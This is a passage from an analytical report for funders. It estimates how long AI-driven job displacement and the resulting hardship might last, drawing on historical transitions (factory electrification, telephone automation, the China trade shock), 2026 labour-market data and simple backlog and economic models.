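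METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is compatible with this result, because AI can speed up researchers who choose the questions and check the answers even if it can't write a good paper alone. If agents began to pass STABL's tests, the case for a transition lasting decades would weaken, by its proponents' own account.

The estimate of decades therefore assumes no recursive self-improvement. A funder who thinks there is a 40% chance of recursive self-improvement, for example, can rely fully on the estimate only in the other 60% of cases. If it does happen, outside obstacles might still slow the transition, but the history of earlier technologies would be a weaker guide to how much.

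The estimate also depends on policy. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. STABL's founders start from this bottleneck and ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow diffusion but favour reforms that would speed it up. If governments adopted many of those reforms, the slowest industries would catch up and the transition would be shorter.

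### Objections and replies

#### AI could adapt to the organisation

Firms had to rearrange their work around earlier technologies, as factories did for electricity. Newman suggests that AI might adapt to the job instead. A software agent that could use a firm's existing programs, read its files and question its staff might not need a new workflow. Adaptation would then take less time as models improved, so a breakthrough would shorten the transition even if adoption set the pace.

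The essay gives two replies to this objection. The first is that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading. The second is that safety limits how much work firms hand over, because of existing laws, new regulations, customers' preferences and the fear of liability. The second reply will probably hold for longer. A better agent might learn unwritten practices by working alongside people, as a new employee does, but it would still need a regulator's permission to practise medicine. The objection is therefore strongest for office work that needs no licence and where mistakes are easy to fix.

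#### New firms could replace slow ones

An industry can change before its existing firms do if newcomers take their customers. Newman mentions nimble startups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that new companies are trying out "AI first" structures in law, banking and commercial insurance. It also describes an experiment in which researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained randomly chosen early-stage startups in ways to use AI. These startups earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. That is strong evidence that AI helps young firms, but the experiment didn't compare them with large established companies.

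Replacing established firms takes time too. Suppose AI-first firms have 1% of a market whose total size stays the same. They would need almost ten years to win half the market if their sales grew by 50% a year, or a little under six if their sales doubled every year, far less than several decades in either case.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety rules and liability also apply to newcomers. Their reply depends on governments keeping the rules in place. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that in AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones free of some of these barriers. Competition between the two countries could push real governments to relax their rules too.

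#### AI could do the new jobs as well

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that a fully general AI differs from every earlier technology because it could also do any new jobs it created. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of instructing and overseeing AI systems, but theahura sees no reason why AI could not manage other AI systems too.

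This argument is about where the transition ends. It assumes that AI will eventually do any job it does better than people, but it includes no dates, so the change could still take forty years. If theahura is right, though, need could rise to a higher level and stay there.

#### The thesis may be hard to refute

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim and say that many readers find it almost tautological. When the AI 2027 authors ask them what 2035 or 2045 will look like, they decline to offer a scenario because they think such forecasts make sense only within the other worldview. Slow change would fit their thesis, and if change were fast, they could attribute it to the discontinuity they now allow for.

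Economic data do not yet show whether the transition will be slow or fast. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI affects jobs slowly. He cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But these figures would look much the same just before a fast transition began.

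Some parts of the thesis are testable. Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025. In November 2025, they and the AI 2027 team published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, both sides expected that, until at least 2029, AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability. Eli Lifland, who signed the statement, has since moved away from this view, as his November 2026 forecast for white-collar work shows.

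A funder can also set its own test. For example, it could decide in advance to abandon the estimate that the transition in office work would take decades if office employment fell by a quarter within five years and a recession didn't explain it.

### Is there a middle position?

Narayanan and Kapoor give funders a reason not to plan for seventeen years as a compromise between a four-year transition and a thirty-year one. Their view and AI 2027 rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, so combining parts of both may produce a theory that contradicts itself. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. They also suggest that their view may already be the moderate one, since comparing AI to electricity sounds sceptical only in Silicon Valley.

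Tawil's paper offers a way to test this. He sorts opinions about AI and jobs into three camps, which differ on when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly it will create new jobs. Tawil places the camps as follows.

| Camp | When AI will do many tasks reliably | Job creation | People he places there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5–10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek |
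| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderate | Narayanan, Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | Views vary | Strong | Marc Andreessen, David Autor |

The excited camp does not fit on a scale from AI 2027 to normal technology, because its members can expect AI to spread quickly and still expect most displaced workers to find new jobs. Adoption speed and job creation can therefore vary separately, and each combination suggests a different need curve. The table below is inferred from Tawil's two questions and does not appear in his paper.

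| | Many new jobs that displaced workers can do | Few such jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | Short peak | Step up that never falls |
| Slow adoption | Little extra need in any one year | Long rise that may not fall back |

Tawil's first question has its own weakness, because it combines what AI can do with how fast employers adopt it. Some members of the patient camp, such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, doubt that current methods can overcome AI's main limitations, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on that doubt. AI's results in mathematics later in 2026 count against the doubts about capability but barely weaken the argument about adoption. A funder should not discard the slow forecast just because some of its supporters underestimated the models.

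Different views could also be right at different times. Tawil suggests that the patient camp may be right at first, while practical difficulties hold back adoption, but that a research breakthrough could then remove those difficulties and abruptly prove one of the other camps right. Narayanan's "unless and until" allows for the same sequence. Industries could also change at different speeds. For example, call centres might take five years and hospitals thirty.

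Narayanan and Kapoor are right that averaging the two lengths makes little sense, since neither account predicts seventeen years. But the economy can follow one account for a while and then the other. Suppose adoption is slow for eight years, and 15% of the eventual job losses happen in that time. A breakthrough then lets agents work without redesigned workflows, and another 60% happen in the next four years. Need would rise slowly and then peak sharply, and a foundation that spent its endowment evenly over twelve years would have only a third of it left when the peak began.

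## Checking both estimates against past transitions and current data

Factory electrification, the slow growth of British wages during industrialisation and the automation of US telephone exchanges each took between 45 and 60 years. These durations are closer to the normal technology view than to the compressed-transition view. But a long national transition can include a decade of very fast change, and the change can arrive in a single town in one day. Data on AI and jobs up to late 2026 do not show which view is right, because both allow for small effects at first.

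### Past transitions

The length of a transition depends on what historians measure and which events they treat as its start and end.

| Transition | Start | End | Measure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification of US factories | 1884 | 1929 | Electric motors' share of the capacity for driving machinery, from first use to about 78% | 45 years |
| Productivity surge in the same factories | 1919 | 1929 | Output relative to labour and capital | 10 years |
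| Slow growth of British wages | 1780 | 1840 | Real wages compared with output per worker | 60 years |
| Automation of AT&T's telephone exchanges | 1919 | 1978 | First dial telephones to last manual exchange | 59 years |
| Automation of one small city's exchange | Day of the switch | Same day | Who connects local calls | A few minutes, after 2–3 years of preparation |

#### Factory electrification

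Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in the United States. By 1929, electric motors provided about 78%, according to Devine (1983). That was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

The productivity gains came late. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few exceptional industries do not explain the surge.

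Manufacturers were slow to change because their old plants still worked. Many added electric motors to buildings designed for steam or water power, where one motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines. In the 1920s, they built new plants with a separate motor for each machine. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

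A fall in the real price of electricity from utilities also helped, as did the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarcer. Real hourly pay in industry was 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. No one could have predicted when the surge would come from the quality of electric motors alone.

Duration is counted from the start of the large effects, so the first 35 of electrification's 45 years, when it had little effect on productivity, don't count. Electrification is therefore at least as much evidence for a long wait followed by a fast change as for a long transition. It provides less evidence about need, because David and Wright measured power and productivity rather than job losses. Average pay was higher in the years when factories changed fastest.

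#### Engels' pause

In the 1840s, Friedrich Engels described English workers who stayed poor while industrialists grew rich. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) uses his name for the period when British output per worker rose but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) hardly did. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%, with no growth in real wages from 1800 to 1830. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

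Allen explains both halves with one model. New technology made capital more valuable, so the return on it rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved and invested part of their profits. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise along with productivity.

Other economists dispute the facts or the cause. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures show, though Allen does not find Clark's data convincing. Another explanation is that bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and import restrictions made food expensive. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of earnings, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. In his account,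 wages roughly kept up with productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers made, but not when adjusted for the prices of what they bought. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of technology badly hurting labour's share.

If Allen is right, technology can hold back pay for decades before workers benefit. But if Crafts is right that much of the squeeze had other causes, its length is weak evidence of how long AI would hold pay down.

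Either way, this case is hard to use as evidence against a short peak in need, because national average wages do not show when a particular trade or town lost its work. A flat average could hide many short crises. Allen's figures do suggest a kind of need that help for the unemployed would not reach, since most of the people whose wages stagnated had jobs.

#### Telephone operators

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. An automatic switch existed by 1889. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, but did not replace its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, until June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why automation took so long.

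AT&T had enough money and expertise and made its own equipment, but automation was difficult because the operators' work affected almost everything else the company did, including its prices, billing and equipment. AT&T had to change these and adapt the switch to its business before automation was worthwhile. Even then, it was worthwhile mainly in large cities, where the number of possible connections had made manual switching slow and costly. Smaller places had to wait until the technology improved or their own networks grew.

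The change to dial telephones was sudden wherever it happened. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the telephone company usually switched every subscriber to dial at once. The company spent two or three years getting regulatory approval, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories, but the switch itself took a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators then fell by 50–80%.

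Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939, 14 years later. Across the Bell system, AT&T's national network, 32% of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

Young women who entered the labour market after their city's switch were as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. Women who were already operators did worse, and a decade later those over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched. An employment rate for all young women would have shown almost none of this harm.

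Local peaks in need can add up to a flat national total. Suppose 100 towns each have 1,000 operators, two towns automate every year for fifty years, and each operator who loses her job needs help for three years. After the first few years, about 6,000 people need help at any time, and the total stays there for nearly half a century. But in each town, the number of people needing help jumps from zero to 1,000 when the town automates, then falls back to zero three years later.

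A national funder in this example could spend the same amount every year and still respond to sharp peaks in need, if it could move money between towns. A local foundation would have to save for decades and then spend heavily for three years. Both would have some warning, because larger cities generally switched earlier and the companies' preparations were easy to see.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a telephone exchange may be an employer or an occupation rather than a town. Brookings points out that many highly exposed jobs (those with many tasks that AI could do or help with), such as office administration, are not especially concentrated in particular local labour markets. A company can also introduce the same software in all its offices on the same day. If insurers automated claims handling in 2029 and banks automated loan processing in 2034, each group of workers, spread across the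 country, would face its own short crisis.

#### Differences between AI and earlier technologies

*AI needs less new equipment in each workplace.* Manufacturers had to build new plants, and AT&T had to replace switchboards and telephones. Employers can use AI on computers they already have, so the need for new equipment, one major cause of delay, matters much less for office work. It still applies to robots. The other cause, the need to change everything connected to a task, applies to AI as well.

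*AI affects many occupations at once.* Telephone operators made up about 2% of working women in 1920, and many women could become secretaries instead. AI can do parts of both jobs. If it displaced people from most kinds of office work within a few years, they would have fewer similar jobs to move into. Feigenbaum and Gross found signs of worse effects where demand for labour was weak, such as during the Great Depression.

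*AI can help to improve itself, unlike electric motors.* Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, says AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that speeds up research. Barr (2026), *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, puts personal computers in the same category, so AI is not unique in this respect. But the lengths of past transitions would be a poor guide if AI took over the research on its own successors.

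The cases chosen also over-represent slow change. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics as important technologies that spread quickly because users had to change little else. AI could follow either pattern. A tool that flags suspicious bank payments can fit into an existing process, while one that takes over a hospital's scheduling may need changes in every department.

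The record therefore supports the view that a national transition would take several decades if AI does not take over its own development. It is much weaker evidence that the change would be gradual for the people living through it.

### Current data on AI and work

#### Use by firms and workers

Barr reports that 17% of firms in the US Census Bureau's national survey of businesses used AI in December 2025. By December 2026, the share was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. It was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

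These two readings are not enough to forecast how long adoption will take. The share would reach 80% in about seven years if it kept rising by eight percentage points a year, but in about three if it kept growing by nearly half each year.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares several of them. More than 40% of employed people in a national household survey used AI at work, and more than half of the clients of Ramp, an expense management company, paid for AI tools. Ramp's clients are more likely than other firms to be in technology. Large firms also use AI more, so surveys that weight firms by number of employees produce higher figures than surveys that weight every firm equally. The differences shrink a good deal when researchers weight the surveys the same way.

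In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). About seven in ten workers who used AI therefore used it less than daily.

#### Effects on profits and staffing

Companies are using AI more, but they are not yet more likely to report a financial benefit. In an earlier McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, cited by Barr, the share using generative AI in at least one part of the business rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

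Flat profits do not show that AI is failing. Barr notes that after manufacturers adopt a new technology, their productivity often falls before it rises, because reorganising is expensive. Similarly, firms bought many personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable returns did not appear until the late 1990s, according to SIEPR.

SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in the Census data noted any effect of AI on employment, and that as many reported gains as losses. In another study, employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so this does not prove that AI created the jobs.

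#### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of change is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data for the whole period.

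They rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025.

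Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that widespread displacement has not happened.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Some differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT came out. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release.

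Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the losses were mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. Higher interest rates do not explain that pattern. Their reply makes some effect of AI plausible, particularly in the later years, but they do not claim to have measured that effect.

Studies from other countries also have mixed results. Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring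 decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI contributed to the decline.

Unemployment has not yet risen more in the occupations most exposed to AI either. According to SIEPR, the US unemployment rate rose between 2022 and early 2026 by 0.77 percentage points for workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points for those in the least exposed fifth.

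#### Why the data fit both views

The same measures would look very different once a transition was well under way. The table gives rough expectations, not forecasts from the surveys.

| Measure | Two years into a three-year transition | Two years into a thirty-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | Most firms use it, many of them throughout the business | More firms use it, mostly for a few tasks |
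| Workers' use of AI | Most remaining office workers use it daily | Daily use rises by a few points a year |
| Effect on profits | Most companies report one, and many have cut their wage bills | More companies report one, but reorganisation costs hold it down |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Experienced workers are losing jobs too, mainly through layoffs | The gap is still mostly among the young, and slow hiring is still the main cause |

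The 2026 readings look more like the right-hand column. Barr likewise said in February that the evidence so far was more consistent with gradual adoption, but that this did not rule out a more extreme outcome. The readings also fit a three-year transition that has not started or has only just begun.

Suppose AI eventually displaces 20 million US workers. In the slow case, it displaces them evenly over thirty years, starting in January 2026. In the fast case, it displaces them evenly over three years, starting in January 2028.

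| End of year | Total displaced, slow case | Total displaced, fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 million | 0 |
| 2027 | 1.3 million | 0 |
| 2028 | 2.0 million | 6.7 million |
| 2029 | 2.7 million | 13.3 million |
| 2030 | 3.3 million | 20 million |

The slow case produces more job losses than the fast case for the first two years. The order reverses during 2028, and by the end of that year a third of the fast case's losses have happened. A funder that waited for annual statistics to confirm a three-year transition would miss much of it.

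The current data are strong evidence against a three-year transition that began in 2023, since most of its job losses would have happened by now. They also slightly lower the chance of a fast transition in future. Suppose a funder initially considers a fast and a slow transition equally likely, and thinks data this stable would appear 95% of the time if the transition were slow and 70% of the time if it were fast, because a fast one might already have begun. The probability of a fast transition then falls from 50% to about 42%, which is too small a change to justify dropping either plan.

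Brookings is also cautious, because researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed and AI is improving so quickly that findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next. Over the past three years, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did in the early years of office computers and of the commercial internet. This suggests that a fast transition has not begun, but the pace could change within a year.

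### Indicators that would separate the two views

A useful indicator has to change early in a fast transition and stay fairly steady in a slow one. The share of firms that use AI is a poor indicator because it could reach 80% in either case.

**Hours of work done by AI** would probably change first, and they are more informative than counts of users. Researchers could survey managers every few months about how many hours of paid work AI does with little supervision. A rise would not prove that jobs were disappearing, since firms might use the extra capacity to produce more.

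**Layoffs outside software** would be stronger evidence, especially if experienced workers lost their jobs in several industries at once. Layoffs in one occupation could be a local peak like the one telephone operators went through. Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable because, as Brookings notes, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. A funder should count all layoffs in exposed occupations, whatever reason the employer gives.

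**The length of unemployment** shows whether displaced workers are finding new jobs, but the usual measure, the average time that unemployed people have been out of work, can be misleading. When many people lose their jobs at once, the average falls at first because so many of the unemployed are newly out of work. A better measure is how many of the people who lost their jobs in a given month are working six months later.

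**Labour force participation**, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one, would probably change last, because displaced workers usually search for a while before giving up. Participation also falls as a population ages, so the rate for people aged 25–54 is more informative. A lasting fall in that rate would be a warning of persistent need, even if it came too late to show how fast the transition was happening.

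A recession could produce several of these signs without AI. Output helps to distinguish a recession from an AI transition. It falls along with employment in an ordinary recession, whereas in Barr's rapid scenario, which he calls a "jobless boom", the economy becomes far more productive while layoffs soar. Both could also happen at once, and a funder might then need a year or more to tell them apart.

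The thresholds below are illustrative. A funder that plans to release money when an indicator moves should look for at least two or three of these changes together.

| Indicator | Reading that favours about three years | Reading that favours about thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of paid work done by AI | Doubles every six months and passes 10% of all hours | Rises by a percentage point or less a year |
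| Layoffs of experienced workers outside software | Up by half within a year in at least three exposed industries | Close to normal, or high in only one industry at a time |
| Displaced workers back in a job after six months | Share falls by ten points or more within a year | Share stays close to that for less exposed jobs |
| Output and employment | Output grows strongly while total employment falls | Output and employment grow together |
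| Labour force participation, ages 25–54 | Falls by two points or more within two years | Changes by less than half a point |

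## Working out how long need lasts after jobs are lost

Four years of job losses can cause much more than four years of need. Displaced workers may wait a long time for new jobs, give up looking, or take jobs that pay less. A funder therefore has to estimate both how quickly AI displaces workers and how quickly those workers can find new jobs.

### A backlog example

Suppose AI displaces 12 million workers, and the economy can absorb 1 million of them a year. The backlog of displaced workers still waiting for new jobs grows in any year when more than 1 million people lose their jobs.

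If the job losses are spread over four years, 3 million people join the backlog each year and 1 million leave it. The backlog reaches 8 million at the end of year 4, then shrinks by 1 million a year and clears at the end of year 12. If the losses are spread over eight years, the backlog peaks at 4 million and also clears at the end of year 12. If they are spread over 20 years, only 600,000 people lose their jobs each year, and no backlog forms.

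| Displacement window | Job losses per year | Largest backlog | Backlog clears | Total waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3 million | 8 million | End of year 12 | 48 million person-years | 4 years |
| 8 years | 1.5 million | 4 million | End of year 12 | 24 million person-years | 2 years |
| 20 years | 0.6 million | None | Never forms | None | None |

One person-year is one person waiting for one year. For N displaced workers, a capacity of C workers a year and a displacement window of W years, the general formulas are:

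largest backlog = N − C × W

years until the backlog clears = N ÷ C

person-years of waiting = ½ × (N ÷ C) × (N − C × W)

The formulas apply whenever W is shorter than N ÷ C. The second formula does not contain W, so faster job losses make the backlog larger but don't change the date it clears.

Capacity matters much more. With a four-year window and a capacity of 2 million a year, the backlog would clear in year 6, after 12 million person-years of waiting. With a capacity of 500,000 a year, it would clear in year 24, after 120 million person-years of waiting. A funder therefore can't work out how long the need would last from the speed of AI alone.

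Need also starts later than the backlog, because people first live on their savings and unemployment benefits. If these cover each worker's first year, and people find jobs in the order they lost them, the number in need in the four-year case would peak at 7 million at the end of year 5, a year after the last job losses.

The example assumes that the total number of job losses is the same at any speed, that the losses are spread evenly over the window, and that capacity never changes. It also assumes that nobody stops looking for work. Workers who give up leave the backlog but may need just as much help as before.

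Capacity could well fall as AI spreads. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI systems cost 70% as much as human workers and compete with them for openings. Firms grow from 250 positions to 312, but AI ends up with about a third of all employment, and unemployment is 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI. About 94% of dismissed workers find another job at some point. Even when the simulation bans dismissals, five fewer people have jobs at the end, because AI wins openings that people would have filled.

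The model economy is very small, so its percentages are not forecasts, but the same effect would lengthen the wait in the backlog example. If capacity fell to 500,000 a year during the four years of job losses and then returned to 1 million, the backlog would peak at 10 million and clear in year 14.

Capacity also depends on whether growing industries can use the people who lose their jobs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI replaces some kinds of workers and complements others. The transition phase is longest when the AI industry hires mostly workers whom AI complements, because the workers it replaces then have few jobs to move into. The model measures the length of this phase by how much AI has to improve before the phase ends, so it could still last only a few years if AI improves quickly.

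### When workers give up

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when a crowded job market drives people out of the labour force. The Inter-American Development Bank published the paper in April 2026, and a February version gives detailed numerical results.

In the model, AI eventually takes over the work of 35% of workers, however fast firms adopt it. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Each year, about 20% of the displaced workers who are still looking retrain and move into jobs that AI does not do. Others become discouraged and leave the labour force for good. The yearly rate at which they do so is:

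discouragement rate = 0.02 + 0.12 × congestion − 0.15 × wage

Congestion is the number of people losing their jobs divided by the number completing retraining over the same period. The wage is pay in the remaining jobs, relative to its starting level of 1. It falls as retrained workers compete for those jobs. (If the formula gives a negative number, the rate is zero.)

If pay has fallen by 10%, the discouragement rate is 0.5% a year when one person loses a job for every person who completes retraining, and 24.5% a year when three people lose jobs. At the higher rate, more people give up than find new work.

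The table compares three adoption speeds. The first two rows of results follow from the model's formula for adoption.

| | Slow adoption | Best speed for society | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed parameter | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 29 | 12 | 4 |
| Job losses at their peak, as a yearly share of the workforce | 1.3% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Share of the workforce that leaves for good | 7% | 11% | 15% |

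Job losses peak in year 3 under fast adoption and in year 20 under slow adoption. About one in five displaced workers eventually gives up looking for work in the slow case, and more than two in five do in the fast one. From about year 33, those who stay in the workforce earn more under fast adoption than under slow adoption, because fewer people compete for the remaining jobs. A funder that looked only at average wages could therefore miss the people in greatest need.

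The best speed for society balances earlier gains in output against the harm to displaced workers. Levy Yeyati treats a year of permanent exit from the workforce as five times as harmful as a year of unemployment. In his model, firms adopt AI faster than the best speed because they do not bear the harm from the congestion they cause or from workers leaving for good. He uses 0.90 as an illustrative market speed, at which adoption would go from 10% to 90% in about five years. He did not estimate that figure from data, so the model gives a reason to expect firms to move too fast but does not measure by how much. More retraining capacity would raise the best speed, and Levy Yeyati recommends building it before letting adoption accelerate.

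In this model, retraining capacity grows in proportion to the number of people waiting, so when twice as many are waiting, twice as many find new work each year. The harm comes from people giving up when many others are waiting. Fast adoption would do more damage if the number of retraining places were fixed, as in the backlog example. Retraining in the model also has to represent every route into a new job, since *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reports that very few participants in the US programme it studied received formal retraining.

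Other assumptions make the harm look worse. The main version of the model leaves out new kinds of work and the wage gains that higher output could bring. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that omitting the wage gains overstates the number of people who give up. In an extension with new tasks, fewer people leave, and faster adoption does less harm.

The model also has no retirement, so "for good" means for as long as the simulation runs. In reality, someone who gave up at 55 would reach pension age in about ten years, but someone who gave up at 30 would wait more than thirty, so a four-year displacement window could leave some people needing help for decades. If young people could still find work, need would peak and then decline slowly as the discouraged workers retired.

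### When pay falls instead of employment

People can also find work quickly and still be much worse off. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) models this by assuming that everyone has a job and chooses among 15 groups of occupations, but that switching is difficult. Using data on US job changes from 1976 to 2019, Fan estimates that differences in pay have very little effect on which occupation people choose in the short run.

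AI makes this harder because it affects occupations that require similar skills. But cognitive skills transfer between jobs more easily than manual skills, so office workers have somewhat better options than factory workers had during earlier automation.

Fan asks what would happen if AI grew by 2030 to the scale that robots and conventional software took about four decades to reach.

| | Earlier automation, from 1985 | AI at the same scale by 2030 |
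|---|---|---|
| Share of the change in demand for labour absorbed by people moving between occupations | About two-thirds over the period | Less than a third at first, and another third over the next two decades |
| Share of relative wage losses offset by moving | About half | About a third |

In the fast AI scenario, pay in exposed occupations drops sharply by 2030 compared with pay elsewhere, then recovers gradually. Adoption takes about five years, but the adjustment is still incomplete twenty years after that.

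These are relative wages, so they don't directly measure need. If AI raised general pay by 30% and pay in an exposed occupation fell 20% behind the rest, its workers would still earn 4% more than before. If general pay did not rise, they would earn 20% less. The 2030 date is an assumption, not a forecast. The model is most useful as a warning that low unemployment would not prove that need had ended.

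### When lost wages reduce spending

Job losses can cause further job losses if people who lose their pay buy less. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tests how bad this could become under rapid AI adoption. Firms replace workers, total wages fall, and households spend less. Other firms' profits then shrink, so they replace more workers to save money. New tasks for people counteract this cycle.

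Chen considers three outcomes. In the first, new tasks appear fast enough to make up for the lost work. In the second, labour's share of national income falls and settles at a lower level. In the third, each round of job cuts causes a larger one, and labour's share keeps falling unless the government steps in.

In the rapid scenario, AI capability grows by 20% a year and the government does nothing. Consumer spending falls by 5–12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the 2007–09 recession. The fall is this large partly because the highest-earning fifth of Americans account for about 59% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can do.

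Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast, and several of its assumptions are deliberately severe. For example, it assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn, while owners of capital spend only 15 cents. Chen notes that studies put the figure for owners at 30–40 cents, which would weaken the spiral. Lower prices could also let households buy more, even if their pay did not rise.

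Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different combinations of assumptions. In the median case, new tasks made up for the lost work. About 14% of the simulations ended in a crisis, with demand more than 30% too low. That percentage depends on the range of assumptions Chen chose, so a funder should not treat it as the probability of a crisis.

Chen's tipping point for a crisis is also unreliable. With Chen's main parameter values, the formula puts it at AI capability growth of about 44% a year, even if AI creates no new tasks. Yet Chen uses 40% growth to illustrate an economy already past that point. The paper describes a plausible way for job losses to cause more job losses, but it does not establish how fast AI would have to improve for this to happen.

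In Chen's results, when AI capability grows by 20% a year, labour's share falls from 56% towards zero without transfers to households, but stays above 40% if large transfers start within six months. This implies that the length of need depends on how fast governments act as well as how fast AI improves.

### The China trade shock

The rise of Chinese manufacturing exports is a test of how long harm lasts after its cause stops growing. These exports began to surge in the 1990s and grew even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared parts of the United States that faced more competition from these imports with parts that faced less.

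The shock levelled off around 2010, but its effects kept worsening until 2013, according to a Brookings summary of the study. In 2019, the hardest-hit areas still had lower employment rates and incomes than they would have had with less competition. Over the whole period, overall employment fell by about 86% of the net loss of manufacturing jobs, so growth in other industries made up for little of that loss.

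People did not move away in large numbers, apart from immigrants and some younger adults. Areas with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries suffered most. Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. The main federal programme for workers displaced by trade had a "vanishingly small" effect on average incomes in these areas.

Other local shocks have had long effects. Employment rates in coal-mining areas were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. Areas that the Great Recession hit hardest still had lower employment rates ten years after it officially ended.

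In a published comment, Bertrand (2021) distinguishes the lasting damage to these communities from how much the China shock contributed to the national decline in manufacturing. A funder mainly needs the finding on lasting damage, because it concerns how long people in the affected places needed help.

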